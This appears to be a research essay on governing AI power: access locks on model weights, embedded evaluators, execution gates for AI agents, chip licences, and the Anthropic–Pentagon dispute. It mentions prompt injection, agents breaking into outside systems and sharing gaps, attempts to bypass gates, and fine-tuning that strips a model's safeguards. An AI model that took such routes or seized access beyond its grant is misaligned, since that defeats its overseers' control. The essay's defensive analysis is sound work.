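Whistleblowers matter here because a second approver who refuses a request may be the only witness to it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns, and updates about a report do not go to any director or officer accused in it. A second approver on a security team might qualify for this protection, but an engineer ordered by the head to rebuild the server might not. Anthropic also has its own anti-retaliation policy, which it revised in February 2026 to let staff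 ask informally whether something breaks its safety policy. However, an executive who ignored a non-binding recommendation would not have broken the safety policy.

Forethought would also require AI systems to report attempted coups to independent parties. This could work where no human colleague is present, which is the situation that worries Forethought most. But the AI would have to tell a coup from lawful politics, and many steps towards a coup, such as lobbying, are legal in themselves.

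Contracts between AI companies and governments can restrain both parties. A company can bar a government from using its models against political opponents, and a government can require the company to audit those models for secret loyalties. Forethought favours this approach because neither party can change a contract alone, and would ideally give each party a veto over especially dangerous projects. Critics might reasonably object that such a veto lets an unelected company executive block an elected government's defence policy.

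A contract is also hard to enforce if the company can't see what its customer is doing. Anthropic sells the US government versions of Claude that refuse fewer national-security requests and run on classified networks, and in February 2026 it did not monitor how officials used them. A model that refused requests the contract forbids would enforce some of the terms without monitoring, but only if it could recognise them and the government could not retrain it. Governments can also pressure a supplier by means outside the contract, as the Commerce Department did with its export order on Claude Fable 5.

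### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Outside evaluators usually get little time and limited access to models and technical information. Under Anthropic's roadmap, embedded evaluators would see more of the models and of the company's internal information.

Outside evaluators' choice of what to examine will matter as much as their access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sets out what they should examine, such as a developer's internal incidents and whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. METR carried out two rounds of such assessments in 2026. The paper's recommendations are mostly about misbehaving AI. An evaluator who followed only them could miss an executive's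 misuse of an obedient model, because the model would be doing exactly what its user asked. To catch that, evaluators would need to see who had requested access to which model and why.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access, but access alone doesn't let evaluators stop anything. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. It lists funding, access and independence as topics, but doesn't mention a power to block a training run or refuse access to weights. An evaluator who saw the head of the company start using a model without safeguards could object or tell the board, but couldn't stop the model from running.

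Other outside checks on Anthropic have a similar weakness. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose its directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic picks. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time. After the hacking incidents, OpenAI published an independent review by METR and Anthropic planned one of its own, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026). Such reviews can lead to better controls, but they happen after the damage has been done.

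A company could give evaluators real power by making one of them a key-holder, whose approval the system would require before anyone could open a model without safeguards. But an evaluator who approved a request would then be judging a decision they helped make. The company could avoid this by having one outsider approve requests and another audit them. The key-holder would also need protection from being dismissed after refusing a request, which a law could guarantee more reliably than a promise from the company.

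### Who can rewrite the access rules

A company can guard its weights with several approvals and still let one administrator change the list of approvers. The number of people needed to open a model is then

k = min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ is the number who must approve access and k₂ is the number who must approve a change to the access rules. If three of five officers must agree to open a model, but one engineer can replace the officers on the list, then k is 1. The same is true of caps on outgoing data. An administrator who could raise the cap from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits a second would cut the time to copy a terabyte from nine days to about 13 minutes.

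Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem by requiring extra reviews of some changes to the code that controls its security systems, putting particular teams in charge of critical parts, and making engineers sign their changes. These rules should make it hard for one engineer to remove the two-party lock secretly. In 2025, however, the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and every exception is a possible way around them. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, which adds little protection against somebody who controls how Claude behaves.

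The formula counts people without measuring how independent they are. If the head of the company can dismiss all five officers, their approvals may add little to the head's own. So for both access and changes to the rules, at least one approver has to be someone the head can't replace, such as an independent director, a trustee or an outsider appointed by a regulator. That person might still fail to notice a bad request.

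A delay would also help. A law could require the company to tell every key-holder about a change to the access rules a week before it took effect. The head could still make the change, but the other key-holders would have time to go to the board or a court first. The company would need an exception for urgent security repairs, with its own approvals.

In governments, the problem is that the head of state may control the ministry that configures the weapons. A rule that three generals must approve an order barely constrains a president who can replace them that morning. A legislature could fix the list of approvers by statute and require the weapons to reject any change to it that a judge hasn't also signed. A president could still order engineers to remove the check, and the engineers would have to decide whether to obey.

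Forethought's best reply to these weaknesses is that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Even a lock that its owner could remove would deter them, because removing it takes effort and other people may notice. That seems right while companies depend on human engineers, who can refuse to rebuild a server or tell someone about the order. An executive whose AI systems did all the engineering would no longer face that obstacle. Forethought therefore wants companies to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone get around their security, but the executive may also control that training.

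## The case for requiring authorization before an AI agent acts

Whoever controls an AI system's training can undo its refusals, so some writers would require authorization before an AI agent acts. The agent may propose a payment, a deletion or a software release, and an execution gate outside the model allows or blocks the action. The gate applies the same rules no matter who built the model or whether someone has secretly altered it.

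*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools can change things such as files and accounts as well as read them. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how organisations authorize such actions. They want every important action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. Few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements.

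### Regulating permissions

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argued for such controls in September 2026 in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition. He sympathises with the bill but wants Congress to add rules on what agents may do. A program that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to a company's live systems, run code or spend money would need limited credentials, strict logs, a reliable shutdown mechanism and human approval for high-impact actions.

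He mainly argues that officials can observe an agent's permissions more easily than its intelligence. Developers could spend years disputing whether a model has reached human level, but an agent "either can or cannot reach a protected database". This argument is convincing for permissions somebody has granted, but less convincing for access an agent takes for itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

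Some opponents of new AI laws also favour technical limits on AI agents. Nvidia, whose chief executive thinks existing law is enough, launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that the platform confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. The company using the agent writes the policy, whereas Tsipursky wants regulators to set obligations that a company can't waive.

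### How a gate handles a request

The clearest step-by-step design comes from Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, an unreviewed paper by a single author at the company that develops the gate. It works like this:

1. The gate converts the agent's request into a standard form, so that two requests for the same action look identical. In Fatmi's example, three versions of an email request, with the fields in different orders or an empty extra field, all become the same text. The gate then computes a hash of that text.
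2. It checks the action against a written policy and the current state of the system. The policy can cover who the agent is, what it may do and how much it may spend. The same action, policy and state always produce the same answer.
3. It permits the action, refuses it or defers it to a person. If the gate breaks down or can't find a policy, the action does not go ahead.
4. For a permitted action, it signs a permit that contains the hash and an expiry time. The system that carries out the action verifies the permit first.
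5. It logs the decision. Each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can quietly alter an old entry.

The standard form must keep every detail that affects what the action does. Fatmi's converter removes a stray space from the end of the email, which is harmless, but removing a space from a file name could turn it into the name of a different file. A permit to delete the first file would then also allow deleting the second.

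Checking the agent's identity is not enough either. An employee who isn't allowed to see payroll records might request them through an agent that can open them. The agent's credentials are valid, but the employee had no authority to pass on to it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, as a version of it. An email might contain an instruction to pay a stranger, and the agent would then use its owner's authority to obey. A gate can block the payment without detecting the attack, as long as the stranger's account is not on the list of approved accounts.

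A company may not want to show outsiders the limits it has set for its agent. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, proposes that the agent supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that a particular request is within those limits without revealing them. So far the proposal is a hypothesis with a proof of concept.

None of these checks shows that an action is a good idea. Fatmi deliberately leaves the agent's intentions out of the design, so such a gate would allow a payment to an approved supplier for goods nobody needs.

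### When a gate is only advisory

If an agent has the password to a bank account, it can bypass the gate and go to the bank directly. To prevent this, engineers have to keep such credentials away from the agent and make the bank's system reject any payment without a permit. They have to do this for every route to the money, which security engineers call complete mediation, because the agent could bypass the gate through any route they missed.

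An AI agent that has an ordinary digital wallet's private key controls everything in the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends putting firm limits as close to the wallet as possible. These include spending caps, a list of approved recipients and a sum above which a person must approve the payment. The limits would still apply if the agent ignored its instructions.

A permit can also fail between approval and action. *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026) gives the example of a phone on which an AI assistant asks to send a file to Alice. A secure chip approves the request, but a compromised operating system changes the recipient before the messaging software sends the file. If that software does not check the permit, the chip's approval is "advisory only". Das would require the software to verify the exact recipient,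 a time window of perhaps 30 seconds and a single-use number. This is one independent inventor's design, published as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body.

The expiry time matters most when a company wants to cut off an agent, because the other companies involved may not be told immediately. If permits last ten minutes, the agent can keep using one for up to ten minutes with anyone who has not been told. Permits that last a few seconds would shorten that period, but they would pose the same risk to honest users as very short chip licences.

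Even a gate with no forgotten routes depends on who can change its rules, as the locks on model weights do.

### A payment that needs two shares

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system in which contracts contain clauses that software can check before an agent acts. Each organisation runs its own execution gate, which the paper calls a legal interlock. One kind of clause covers acts that no party may carry out alone, such as payments above a set amount. The credential for such a payment exists only as cryptographic shares, held in separately administered gates. Each gate contributes its share only if its own checks allow the payment.

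Suppose a manufacturer buys steel with borrowed money, and its contract with the lender requires both companies to approve any payment above $50,000. The manufacturer's AI agent proposes to pay a supplier $80,000. The manufacturer's gate compares the payment with the agent's spending authority, and the lender's gate compares it with the terms of the loan. If both allow it, the two shares combine and the payment goes ahead. The completed payment is evidence that both gates approved.

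Suppose the loan does not cover this supplier. The lender's gate then withholds its share, and the manufacturer's share alone can't authorize the payment, even if the manufacturer's chief executive orders it. If the contract doesn't settle whether the loan covers the supplier, the gate can refer the question to a named person, with an exact description of the payment. That person's approval would supply only the lender's share.

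The remaining danger is a change after approval. A hacker might wait until both companies have agreed and then replace the supplier's account number. Under the proposal, when a person approves an act, the gate may carry out only the act described, so a payment to the new account would need a new approval.

Engineers can enforce the same rule with threshold signing, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes as a way for several parties to produce one signature without ever assembling the private key. In a simplified version, the manufacturer holds x₁ and the lender holds x₂, and the private key is their sum, x. Each also picks a secret number for this payment only, k₁ or k₂. A hash that covers the payment's details gives both of them the number e. Each party then computes

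sᵢ = kᵢ + exᵢ

and the signature is s₁ + s₂. If x₁ = 20, x₂ = 35, k₁ = 7, k₂ = 11 and e = 3, the manufacturer computes 67 and the lender 116, so the signature is 183. If the hacker changes the account number, e changes too, say to 5. A valid signature would now be 18 + 5 × 55 = 293, and the old one fails. To correct it, the hacker would have to add 2 × 55, but neither company's computer contains the number 55. Real systems use enormous numbers and extra steps to stop the parties from cheating each other. The bank can check the signature using public values that don't reveal the secrets.

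The principle is much older than computers. Blycha and colleagues describe a tiger-shaped bronze tally, split in two, from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops, unless beacon fires signalled an emergency. A modern contract could include a similar exception, but that would give anyone who wanted to avoid the second approval a reason to declare an emergency.

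A second approval does not have to come from a person. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a rule for releasing payments in which an agent's signature is always necessary, along with one from either its human user or an underwriter who insures the job:

release = A and (U or H)

where A, U and H stand for the signatures of the agent, the underwriter and the human. An ordinary two-of-three rule would let the human and the underwriter pay without the agent, and this one does not. But it does let the agent and the underwriter pay without the human, so a law meant to guarantee human approval would have to name the human as a required signer.

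Extra signatures also take time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, warns that the delay may be incompatible with high-frequency finance. That is a good reason to reserve shared approval for large or unusual payments. The second approver also has to read each request carefully, which people often stop doing when they receive too many.

### Tests of gates and similar controls

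Fatmi tested the Faramesh gate on a single Apple M1 computer with 256 policies loaded. Half of its decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less, and 95% took 9.61 milliseconds or less. Fatmi also tried to bypass the gate by calling tools directly, by using different software to reach them and by reusing an old permit for a new action. Each method failed in all 10,000 attempts. When 64 processes sent a million copies of the same request, the action never ran twice. In 200 simulated failures, the gate always refused or deferred the action.

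The speed results suggest that automatic checks would hardly delay most office work. The security results are harder to interpret. Fatmi also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, and defines the rest as actions that ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, that is seven in every 10,000 actions. Fatmi attributes them to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but a gate that nothing can bypass should have stopped those too. The paper reports no field trial, and the tools in its test were built to demand permits. A real company would first have to find every tool that doesn't.

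Researchers at Flinders University in Australia have tested a related idea on a larger scale. Their software applies fixed rules, outside the model, to AI systems that give advice for public agencies. Blycha and colleagues report that it improved all four leading models in a test with about 12,600 scored answers. In an earlier study of ten models, a simpler version reduced the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. This supports the claim that outside rules can make very different models behave more alike. But both studies tested written answers, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations. In the earlier study, language models also wrote and checked the questions.

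There is less evidence for the two-share payment. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm agents cause with and without the architecture, but have not yet published results. They acknowledge that they still need a formal threat model, which would set out the attacks the system must withstand. It would have to cover companies that collude, gates that forge or suppress their own records, and dishonest operators of the computers that hold the contracts.

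### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden act

If the gate examined each payment separately, the manufacturer's agent could avoid the $50,000 limit by splitting its $80,000 payment into two of $40,000. Surapani and colleagues describe limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

For money, the gate can keep a running total. If the agent has already spent T this week, the gate lets it spend a further amount a on its own authority only if

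T + a ≤ 50,000.

The second $40,000 would bring the total to $80,000, so it would need both companies' approval. This works only if every gate the agent can use shares the same total. Other kinds of action are also much harder to add up. An agent with permission to read customer files, write summaries and email a contractor could combine all three to leak the files.

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove a similar point about lending. Several agents score loan applicants, and each one lowers its estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness when the evidence is uncertain:

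score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent approves scores of at least 600. Two applicants both have an estimate of 620. One has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 10, so the score is 610 and the agent approves the loan. The other has a short history and an uncertainty of 40, so the score is 580 and the agent refuses. A gate that checks whether equal scores receive equal treatment would find nothing wrong. Yet across thousands of decisions, people with short histories would get fewer loans even if they were just as likely to repay.

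De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, of the Santander bank's AI laboratory, therefore propose monitoring the agents' combined results and reducing their permissions when a pattern looks wrong. They illustrate the problem with simulations and do not claim that the bank uses such a system. Such monitoring can limit further damage, but some harm has to occur before a pattern appears.

### The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

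The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight cover systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that score people for credit. An agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers would probably fall outside them. For the systems they cover, the rules correspond to parts of an execution gate but don't require a complete one.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | What it leaves open |
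|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identifying and reducing risks throughout the system's life | Which safeguards to use |
| 12, logging | Automatic records of events | Whether anything checks an action first |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Whether a person approves each action |
| 26, duties of users | Competent overseers, and logs kept for at least six months | Who can refuse an action, and whether software enforces the refusal |

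A gate's log would help a company meet Article 12, and its ability to defer an action to a person would help with Article 14. A company might also comply with ordinary logs and a stop button, but a payment that takes milliseconds would be complete before anyone could press the button. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

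Das similarly reads Article 14 as requiring that people be able to monitor and interrupt a system, but not that they review every message it sends. He also argues that a phone maker could not credibly claim such oversight if it gave outside assistants uncontrolled power to act. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are more cautious, and say they don't claim that the law already requires their architecture.

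Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, is closer to an execution gate. According to the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, people approve an agent's work at checkpoints placed only before critical or irreversible decisions. Technical limits keep the agent within a clear mandate and a defined zone, and "watchdog" agents raise an alarm if it behaves unusually. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the framework as guidance. A company that follows it has to decide in advance which decisions are irreversible, and any it misses may go ahead without approval. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible while a backup exists, but not if the agent has already deleted the backup.

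Ordinary private law could also encourage companies to install gates. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so companies can't count on blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues argue that where the law requires whatever is reasonably practicable, an affordable and effective tool tends to become obligatory. A court would need evidence that gates are effective, and existing tests provide little.

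Under common law, a company that has cut off its agent may still be bound by a deal the agent makes with somebody who had no notice that its authority had ended. Two companies can agree in a contract that a cancellation sent to the other's gate counts as notice. Whether an entry in a public register of agents would count as notice to people outside such a contract depends on legislation, which Blycha and colleagues list among their open questions.

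## The case against built-in limits

An execution gate, a chip licence and a two-key lock each give somebody the power to refuse. Opponents say the holder might abuse this power or an attacker might seize it. Some would rather publish model weights, so that no single company or state controls the most capable systems.

### Abuse by whoever holds the key

A regulator that signs chip licences could use them for purposes unrelated to safety. It could refuse a company whose chatbot embarrasses the government, demand a share of revenue in return for a signature, or approve a friend's training run in a day and a rival's in three months. Delay may be the most tempting abuse, because the regulator can always claim to be checking an application and never has to refuse it.

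Outsiders may also struggle to tell abuse from caution. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its newest models. An analysis on Just Security found no clear reason why the order singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Commerce may have had a good reason, but it had not published one that others could check.

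Sharing the key among several parties makes abuse harder, but Sastry and colleagues concede that their vetoes can block useful work. Unclear rules make both problems worse. Frazier criticises kill switches for having vague triggers, and the same criticism applies to licences.

The best reply is that the law can bind the key-holder as well as the company. It can split the key among independent parties, so that no single official can sell or withhold a licence. It can also limit when they may refuse to sign, for example to cases where a model has failed a specified safety test. A chip can't check whether the model failed, so a court has to. But courts are slow, and if the chips stay off during the case, a key-holder who loses will still have delayed the company for months.

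An expiry date can favour either the company or the government. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 or 90 days, freeing the company if officials did nothing. But if officials do nothing when a chip licence expires, the company has to stop, even if it has won in court. If legislators want inaction to favour the company, engineers have to build that into the signing system, perhaps by giving a judge a key that can issue short licences during a case. The judge might then keep a dangerous training run going by mistake.

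### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Department's use but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 it refused to lift these two, and the Department designated it a supply chain risk.

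On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had other suppliers, which would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

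The Department didn't need Anthropic's approval to run the model, so Anthropic was not a key-holder in the strict sense. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. However, Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and that training remains in the model after delivery.

The government's best argument is that elected officials, who answer to voters and courts, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for missions that depend on its product. Officials feared that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two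 pieces of evidence they gave the appeals court. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms.

Anthropic told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for what AI can do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. He also said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence Steptoe describes. As for the refusals, the incident before the district court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

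In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) make a broader case for such limits. They argue that national law can permit what international human rights law forbids, and that a government may ignore its own laws. They also argue that a company that accepts "all lawful use" in the United States will find it harder to resist the same demand from a more repressive state.

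The courts have reached different results because the Department made two designations under different statutes. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin struck down one, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although she accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the other covers "any person".

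The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". It held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

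Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation. The appeals ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

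The dispute supports both the fear of private vetoes and the fear that governments will punish a refusal. It also shows how slowly courts can protect a company in this position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict. The Department therefore had more than six months to remove Claude before the court ruled on whether it could.

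After Anthropic's refusal, the Department looked elsewhere for the same capabilities. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier can restrain a state only when the state can't easily replace it, which is also when the objection to an unelected company's veto is strongest.

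The appeals ruling also makes technical limits riskier for suppliers, since a company that openly builds refusals into a model may lose defence work. Such limits don't always have this effect, since OpenAI's defence contracts also bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' terms may differ in detail. A statute that imposed the same limits on every supplier would stop the Department from choosing whichever company asked for the fewest limits, and would let elected legislators decide what the limits are.

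### Remote controls as a weakness

If an official can switch off a chip remotely, a hacker who takes over the official's system may be able to do so too. Nvidia made this argument in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a hacker who gained control of them could do damage in many places at once. The company also rejects the comparison with remote wiping on a phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use that feature.

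Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to decrypt them, called key escrow. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a chip's key, so neither could listen in alone. According to Nvidia, researchers found flaws that could allow tampering, the stored keys created a central weakness, and the back door undermined users' confidence.

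Nvidia has a commercial interest in this lesson, and Clipper's best-known flaw supports a different one, that people who hold a device may be able to defeat its controls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. A chip licence could fail in the same way. But Clipper's stored keys put private conversations at risk, whereas a licensing key only signs permissions and can't decrypt an owner's data.

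Chinese officials, speaking for Nvidia's customers, have raised similar fears. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the country's cyber regulator as claiming that American AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. Nvidia denied the claim in a statement published in English and Chinese, according to *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

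The US government was only considering tracking requirements at the time. If it had already imposed them, Nvidia could not have issued such a complete denial, and Chinese buyers would have had a stronger reason to choose other chips. That would reduce Nvidia's sales and also weaken the limits, since limits built into a chip only restrain buyers who use it.

Supporters of chip limits can reply that neither location checks nor offline licences need a remote "off" command. A landmark server only receives the chip's answer, and owners load the licences themselves, so a hacker has no command channel to take over. But a licensed chip stops when its licence lapses, so an attacker could disable chips by taking the licensing office offline or destroying its keys.

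The damage from such an attack depends on how early owners renew. Suppose each renewal adds L days to a licence, owners renew r days before expiry, and expiry dates fall evenly across the period. If an attack stops all licensing for T days, where T is at least r and at most r + L, the share of chips that halt is

(T − r) ÷ L.

If 30-day licences were renewed a week early, a three-day outage would stop no chips, and a ten-day outage would stop 10% of them. The same margin would slow down a regulator in an emergency, because each chip would run for another 7 to 37 days after the regulator stopped renewing licences.

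A lapsed licence could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that a missed compliance check should restrict what a chip can do without shutting it down immediately. A hospital could then keep a small model running during an outage. However, slower chips might also be enough for a company head who only wanted to run an existing model without safeguards.

Nvidia's remaining objection is that the owner can't remove the control. Supporters of limits have to accept this, because a limit on unilateral acts is useless if the actor can switch it off. Nvidia assumes that security protects the owner, while supporters think some owners are the danger. The supporters' view is easier to defend for a company with 10,000 chips in a data centre than for a clinic with one chip in a scanner, so a law could exempt small users.

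### Open weights as a check on power

Publishing a model's weights prevents one company or government from having exclusive access to the model. Forethought considers exclusive access one of the main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers look for hidden loyalties or weak safeguards without the developer's permission.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this case mainly for poorer countries. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. The paper cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI cluster performance, and China about 15%. Most other countries have to run small models on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider. The suspension of Claude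 Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the risk of relying on a provider. An American order about foreigners cut off every user, whereas a model they had already downloaded would have kept working.

According to Gomes, restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels, smuggled chips and foreign providers that are harder to inspect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show people evading restrictions, but they concern chips and workplace rules, so they are indirect evidence about what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

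The paper also disputes the main safety argument against open release, which is that users can train away a model's safeguards. It cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid training service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore vulnerable too, if the company lets customers train them. But a company can screen the training data, close the account or withdraw the service, which it can't do when the model is on somebody else's computer.

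Open weights give more power to actors with more computing hardware. If a government with a million AI chips and a university with a hundred download the same model, the government can run thousands of times as many copies. It can also train the model further in secret, which the university may be unable to afford.

The unequal distribution of chips is one reason that open release can't replace limits on compute, and Gomes does not propose that it should. He wants wide distribution of weights together with controls in the hardware, and suggests three initial rules for chips that support them:

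- Training runs above a set threshold must produce a signed record of the computing used and the chips involved.
- The most capable models must run only in attested deployments, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips must prove their compliance at regular intervals or lose some of their capabilities.

Gomes says these initial rules would not restrict how anyone deploys a model, but the second rule appears to do so, because anyone who downloaded a leading model could run it only on approved hardware. His proposal is therefore closer to controlled distribution than to ordinary open release, at least for the strongest models.

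The best reply to advocates of open release is that it can't be undone, even if somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month later, whereas a developer that withholds weights today can still publish them next year. This favours delaying the release of the strongest models for outside testing, even if most models should eventually be open. The delay disadvantages countries that depend on foreign providers, and supervised access could reduce that disadvantage but not remove it.

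Chip controls could restrain a published model only as long as it needed controlled chips to run. Gomes acknowledges that people can already run smaller models on consumer hardware. He also cites an estimate that the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If costs keep falling, a published model that now needs a data centre may later run on machines with no built-in limits.

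## Do technical limits hold against whoever runs the machine?

A limit that people can easily get past has all the drawbacks its opponents describe and few of the benefits. How easy it is to get past depends on who is trying. The owner of a chip can take it apart in a laboratory. An employee or a thief usually works through a network, often with a valid password. An AI agent starts with only the access its task requires, but it can search for gaps continuously, and in 2026 agents shared what they found with one another.

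The evidence is uneven too. Most chip limits exist only as designs, so engineers can assess them but have no record of attacks to study. Companies say little about attempts to steal their models. There is much more evidence about AI agents, because several got onto the internet or into outside systems during tests in 2026, and the organisations responsible published accounts.

### How ready the chip limits are

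In April 2026 Ansari graded the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it. The grades adapt technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate inventions from 1 for a bare idea to 9 for a proven system. Ansari read the policy literature from 2022 to 2026 alongside engineering research on secure hardware, merged overlapping proposals, and graded each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower grade.

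| Grade | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Compute meters and off-switches in chips, flexHEGs |
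| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Multi-party signing of training runs, speed caps built into chips |

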